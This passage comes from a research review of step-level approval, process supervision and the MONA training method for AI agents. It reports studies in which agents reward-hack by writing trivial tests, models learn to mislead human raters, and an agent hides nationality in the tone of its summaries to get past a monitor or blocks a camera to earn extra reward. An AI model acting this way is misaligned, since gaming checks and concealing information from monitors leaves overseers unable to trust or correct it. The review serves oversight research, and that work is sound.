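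The share of approved steps was clearly a better guide than the outcome verdict for the two Qwen judges, but slightly worse for the other three. Combining the two measures improved on the outcome verdict for every judge, but the task counts are small. All the percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so the best judge's improvement from 56.6% to 64.2% is a difference of four tasks (34 against 30). Even if the combination got those four extra tasks right and lost none, a four-to-nil split in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The five comparisons also aren't independent evidence, because they appear to use the same tasks and runs.

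Part of the improvement may come from breaking ties rather than from judging steps in particular. If the judge passes four of the eight runs, the outcome method takes the first of them, while the combined method chooses among all four. A finer outcome score, such as a probability of success, might have helped as much. The standard instructions also required the judge to analyse every step before giving its outcome verdict, so the outcome method probably made some use of the steps too.

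With all five judges, choosing runs by their share of approved steps solved two to four more tasks than choosing by their number of approved steps. This makes sense on GAIA, where failed runs tend to be longer and so have more steps that could be approved. The experiment did not test choosing runs by the product or minimum across steps, or by the last step alone.

In the most informative test, the judges assessed each step on its own, without the error-propagation rule. This is closer to how a person approves steps as they happen.

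| Judge | Outcome verdict alone | With steps, errors propagated | With steps, judged independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, without thinking | 56.6% | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Without the rule, the two strongest judges did worse with step labels than with their outcome verdicts alone. Step labels helped these judges only when the labels recorded whether an earlier error still affected the run. Fan and colleagues conclude that propagation helps when the judge can reliably identify how one error leads to others. The differences are again only a few tasks, but they don't support the idea that a strong judge can pick better runs by approving each step separately.

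In a separate experiment, the researchers also used the benchmark's human step labels to train a model as a judge. Training on 800 labelled runs raised its agreement with the human labels on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Since the benchmark contains five runs of each task, some of those 200 may have involved tasks the model had already seen in training. The researchers didn't test whether the trained judge picked better runs.

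### Describing steps instead of approving them

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, present CRATE, a method for judging runs by agents that operate phones. For each step, a model is given the task, the screen before the action and the action itself. It describes what is relevant on the screen and what the action will do, but doesn't approve or reject the step. A second stage uses all the descriptions and the final screenshot to list the conditions that the task sets and check for clear evidence that the agent met each one. If any condition is unmet or unclear, the run counts as a failure.

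In one task, an agent had to open two articles but opened only one. A person approving its steps might have found nothing wrong with them. CRATE marked the run as a failure because the descriptions showed only one opened article, while a competing method marked it as a success.

The researchers used 62 runs by one agent on a real phone to test how useful the descriptions were. People had labelled 24 of the runs successful and 38 failed. These counts, for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, are reconstructed from the published percentages.

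| What the model saw before deciding | Successful runs passed (of 24) | Failed runs passed (of 38) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions and screenshots | 24 | 26 | 58% |
| Final screenshot only | 15 | 2 | 82% |
| Step descriptions and final screenshot | 22 | 8 | 84% |

The model was far too lenient when given the raw record, with a false approval rate of 68%. The rate fell to 21% with step descriptions and to 5% with the final screenshot alone. The descriptions mainly helped the model recognise successes that the final screenshot didn't show. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy varied little between the three inputs (79%, 77% and 81%).

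The final screenshot might be a better basis than the step descriptions for choosing among several attempts, even though its overall accuracy was slightly lower. When the model passed a run based on the final screenshot, the run had succeeded in 15 of 17 cases (88%), compared with 22 of 30 (73%) when it used the step descriptions. Missing a success matters little if another successful attempt is available. But this is a guess based on small numbers, and Yang and colleagues didn't test best-of-N selection. They also didn't test CRATE as a reward for training, where an agent could learn to produce screens that mislead it.

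On AndroidWorld, CRATE agreed with the benchmark's rules on 93% of runs, and a method that relied on the final state agreed on 91%.

### Process and outcome supervision in mathematics

The case for scoring steps comes largely from mathematics. Lightman and colleagues compared judges trained on final answers (outcome supervision) with judges trained on human labels for each reasoning step (process supervision). According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), process supervision improved performance by about 8% over outcome supervision. One likely reason is that outcome supervision rewards a judge for approving flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

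On easier problems, Uesato and colleagues found that process supervision had less benefit for the final answer. Outcome supervision was enough to keep wrong answers low, and it needed fewer labels. Process supervision, or something that approximated it, helped keep reasoning errors low. The researchers generally recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Many agent tasks have no such measure, so process feedback looks attractive for them, but they are also the tasks on which it is hardest to check whether the feedback works.

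### Step scores that nobody approved

A process reward model scores individual steps, but it often doesn't imitate human approval. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that step labels come mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations, like the Monte Carlo scores mentioned earlier. With the second method, a step scores 0.75 if six of eight continuations from it succeed.

A score based on how often runs succeed after a given step can differ sharply from human approval. Suppose a coding agent marks a failing test to be skipped, and the benchmark counts a run as successful if no test fails. Runs that continue from that step will succeed more often, so the step gets a high score, but a careful programmer would reject it. If a judge trained on these scores picks more runs that pass, we can't conclude that a judge trained on human approval would too.

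*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, so researchers must estimate it from outcomes. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on process reward models still focuses on formal reasoning, where logic can establish whether a step is right. Judging the steps of an agent that searches for information also requires checking that the pages it found support its claims. *PRO-Step* therefore trains a judge to assess both the reasoning and the evidence at each step.

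*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on scores from these judge models can learn to exploit the judge's flaws without reasoning any better. To reduce labeling errors, *LeanPRM* produces its labels with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with fixed checks on each operation's inputs and outputs. Neither approach would work for an action whose value depends on what the user wants.

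### Training that raises approval without raising success

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted a language model's wrong answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains the language model to get high scores from it. People in the study judged whole answers and programs, not individual steps.

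In one task, the model answered questions about long passages. The 35 raters saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers tried one reward model based on judgments of similar arguments and another based on general chat preferences. In the other task, the model wrote programs, which ten students had ten minutes to assess and could test on their own examples.

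| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose after the training. If raters approved 80% of correct programs both before and after it, they would have gone from being 2.7 times as likely to approve a correct program as an incorrect one to 1.7 times as likely.

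For programming, the researchers used a stand-in for raters' judgments, rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this because raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program. The stand-in correlated with raters' judgments at 0.59, almost as strongly as raters' judgments correlated with each other (0.63). After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all the tests that a rater wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests.

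*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on much of this evidence. They found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected these problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They did not redo the other experiments, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

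Raters in the original study did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, but it's unclear whether ordinary training would produce such models. The study therefore supports the claim that a flawed reward can make errors harder to notice more strongly than the claim that RLHF usually does so. The shopping-chatbot experiment by Liang and colleagues separately supports the general concern, since early ratings didn't predict success for the chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction.

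### What a rater has to assume about the agent

A reviewer who approves a step in advance has to guess how the agent will continue. Suppose an agent proposes to fix the discount bug by rewriting the whole checkout. This may be the best choice if the agent can finish the rewrite, because it would also fix the mobile version, but a small edit would be safer for a weaker agent. A reviewer who misjudges the agent can therefore approve the wrong step even if she understands the code perfectly.

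Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study this problem using people's preferences between two short stretches of behaviour. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better only if the car drives well enough to stay on it.

A simplified version shows how much the rater's belief matters. A safe action earns 0. A risky action leads to a second choice, where the right move earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. If the agent makes the right move with probability *p*, the risky action is worth:

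10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

A rater who believes that *p* is 0.9 values the risky action at 8 and prefers it. If *p* is really 0.4, the action is worth −2, and an agent trained on her preference will do worse than one that takes the safe action.

In the researchers' general model, the rater gives each stretch of behaviour a total, *S*. It adds up how much better each action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation, assuming the agent continues as the rater expects. The probability that she prefers stretch 1 to stretch 2 is:

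P = exp(αS₁) ÷ (exp(αS₁) + exp(αS₂))

The factor α measures how consistently her choices follow these totals. Two raters with the same goals can therefore disagree just because they expect different things of the agent.

The researchers tested the effect of wrong beliefs with simulated raters and an agent that moved around a grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent took a random action a fixed share of the time, and the raters did not always know how often.

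| How often the agent acted randomly | Average return if raters thought it never did | Average return if raters knew the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

The two most erratic agents learned to walk too close to the cliffs unless raters correctly judged how often the agents acted randomly. But an agent that acted randomly 10% of the time learned better from raters who overestimated it than from raters who judged it correctly. When the agent never acted randomly but raters thought it did so 30% of the time, its return fell from 7.92 to 1.71.

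Dandekar and colleagues also showed that real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. Participants saw pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car and chose between faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes would be more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary answers is less clear.

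The researchers suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits or regularly showing them its latest behaviour. Otherwise, raters may keep judging steps by what an earlier version of the agent could do.

### Training on foresight approval

Farquhar and colleagues, who want overseers to judge actions by foresight alone, built a training method on that idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action with the highest value of:

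reward now + expected later rewards

Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), replaces the later rewards with the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be:

reward now + overseer's approval

The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves each step. It gains nothing from an action that merely sets up a high reward later.

In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. A separate model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The agent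 trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the good tests.

Both agents received the same scores for their steps, but ordinary training also rewarded the test-writing step for the easy marks it made possible later. Adding step approval to training is therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking if the training also rewards steps for their later results.

In a second experiment, an agent summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The correct decisions in the invented data always matched the applicant's nationality, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances unfavourably. The agent trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions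 were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, but the agent still hid the information in the tone. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision using the summary, and the result determined the summary's approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary. Many process reward models also get their labels by scoring a step on how its continuations turn out. Such scores may predict success well, but they bring back the incentive MONA is meant to remove.

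Foresight approval has other drawbacks. By design, an agent trained with MONA usually gets less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, and it would be unlikely to discover a good strategy whose value its overseer can't see in advance. MONA doesn't stop reward hacking within a single step, such as writing code that simply returns the answers the tests expect. The agent also has an incentive to make a bad step look good to the overseer, so any feature that sways raters remains a weakness.

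Approval can be useful even when it contains errors. In a third experiment, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole but could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. Even with large errors, the agent could learn to do the task properly, but only if it considered rewards several steps ahead. If it looked too far ahead, it learned to block the camera.

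The approval in these experiments came from language models or formulas, not people, and the tasks with language models had only two steps. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think people can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They see it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.
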